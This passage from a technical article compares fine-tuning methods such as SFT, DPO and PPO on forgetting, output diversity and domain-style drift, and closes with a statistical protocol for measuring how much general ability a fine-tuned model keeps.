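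However, the difference is a misleading measure of harm. DPO scored 22 points higher than SFT on news articles, about the same as GRPO. DPO's difference is large because it also improved far more on Reddit posts. PPO was the method that did harm, scoring 15 points below the SFT model on Reddit posts even though it had trained on them.

DPO did weaken an ability in one of the safety experiments. After SFT on a stronger model's answers, 95.6% of OLMo-3-7B's replies to prompts about violence passed an automatic filter. DPO on pairs that preferred the same stronger model's answers then reduced this to 63.1%. With ORPO and KTO, the pass rate stayed above 95% on the same data. Llama showed no such drop with DPO, so the result may depend on the model.

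Diversity fell more consistently. Each model wrote 16 summaries of the same text, and the researchers measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT on the Reddit data, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. The fixed-data methods' scores dropped to between 0.07 and 0.08 when they trained on pairs in which a stronger model's news summary was preferred to a human one, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25.

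Those pairs also produced some of the highest win rates. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed one template, in which "the article discusses" a topic, "the author" makes an argument, and the article then makes a recommendation. The stronger model's summaries followed it just as often, but only 0.2% of human summaries did. The model judge did not catch this because each summary looked fine on its own.

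The experiment closest to expert judgement used training pairs from a forum where people ask engineers questions, and test questions from a cooking forum. One person asked whether the chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the meat. The untrained Llama answered that they flavour the gravy. The DPO model gave a sensible answer, though not much like a cook's. It treated the question as a problem of heat and fat, answering that the vegetables stop the bird from sticking, soak up the juices and prevent smoke and flare-ups.

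An ordinary model judge did not detect the change, scoring the untrained model 61.4% and the DPO model 61.5% on cooking questions. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong field's style, the DPO model's score dropped by 3.8 points. But a model fine-tuned on cooking answers lost 3.5 points under the same instructions, so the judge may simply have scored more strictly in general.

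General benchmarks would probably miss this kind of change. A model that has learned physicians' preferences could score as well as before on arithmetic and general knowledge, but answer a question about holiday plans with a list of risks.

### Why a model's own answers may help it remember

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than SFT in many experiments. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) for this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues link forgetting to how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. They argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, while SFT may end up much further away.

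Suppose a model answers a medical question with plan A 30% of the time, plan B 10% of the time and a wrong plan 60% of the time, and that A and B are equally good. Reinforcement learning can succeed by dropping the wrong plan and keeping the proportions of the other two, which gives 75% for A and 25% for B. SFT on the answers of a doctor who always chooses B has to raise B to 100%. Both models are now always right, but their divergences from the original are

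$$\log\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.92 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30.$$

The second model learned nothing about which plans are wrong from its extra movement, but it did learn the doctor's preference for B. If the doctor has good reasons for that preference, this is what the developer wanted. A model has to move somewhat to learn a specialist's judgement, and the aim is to avoid movement that only changes irrelevant things such as wording.

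Part of the benefit comes from the data rather than from reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that SFT on answers written by a language model harms other tasks much less than SFT on the reference answers, probably because the model-written answers contain fewer improbable tokens. On-policy distillation should share this advantage, because the student model trains on text it writes itself.

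The reasoning applies only partly to DPO on fixed pairs. If a pair prefers plan B to the wrong plan, the DPO loss approaches zero as the wrong plan's probability does, whether the model ends up choosing A 75% of the time and B 25%, or B almost always. The loss therefore doesn't favour the solution closer to the original model. As explained earlier, $\beta$ only slows movement away from that model, and probability can drift to answers that appear in no pair.

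When the model wrote both answers and a specialist chose between them, the pairs should be closer to the on-policy case, at least early in training. If a specialist wrote the preferred answer, DPO has the same problem as SFT, because it pushes the model towards text it would rarely write.

Training on the model's own answers does not guarantee retention either. In the Reddit experiment, the model trained with PPO forgot part of its own training task. The statistics model lost more of its arithmetic ability with GRPO than with DPO from the same starting point. These are single cases, and the GRPO result depended heavily on the settings, but a developer should still measure forgetting after reinforcement learning.

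### Measuring what the model has kept

The results discussed earlier for teachers' feedback, clinical triage and diagnosis, infertility plans, journal tiers, investment documents, Islamic ethics, code completion and lecture descriptions include no general benchmark. They cannot tell a hospital whether its new triage model still follows instructions as well as before. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) defines the problem as an "intolerable" drop in performance on general data, which means that somebody has to decide how large a drop is tolerable. A short protocol would be:

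1. Before training, choose the benchmarks and set the largest acceptable loss on each. Leave out any benchmark whose practice questions are in the training data, as GSM8K's were for StatLLaMA.
2. Test the original model, the SFT model and the DPO model on the same questions, with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules.
3. Use one set of questions to choose between versions and another to report the result. The best of eight versions on a single test will partly owe its place to luck.
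4. Train each stage at least three times with different random seeds, and report every run.
5. Have people read answers to ordinary requests from outside the specialty, including several answers to the same request. This can reveal a cook who talks like an engineer, or a model with only one template.

Uncertainty is easy to calculate if each model answers the same $n$ questions. Count the questions that changed from right to wrong ($b$) and from wrong to right ($c$). The loss and its approximate 95% margin are

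$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If 80 of 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong and 50 changed from wrong to right, the loss is 3.0 points, with a range from 0.8 to 5.2. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from different questions would give a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and the developer could mistake a real loss for chance.

A model may have lost some of an ability even when the measured loss is not statistically significant. Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to two points, and 62 answers got worse while 58 got better. The measured loss is only 0.4 points, but the range extends to 2.5, so the test does not rule out an unacceptable loss. With 4,000 questions and the same rates of change, the range would end at about 1.5 points, and the model would pass.
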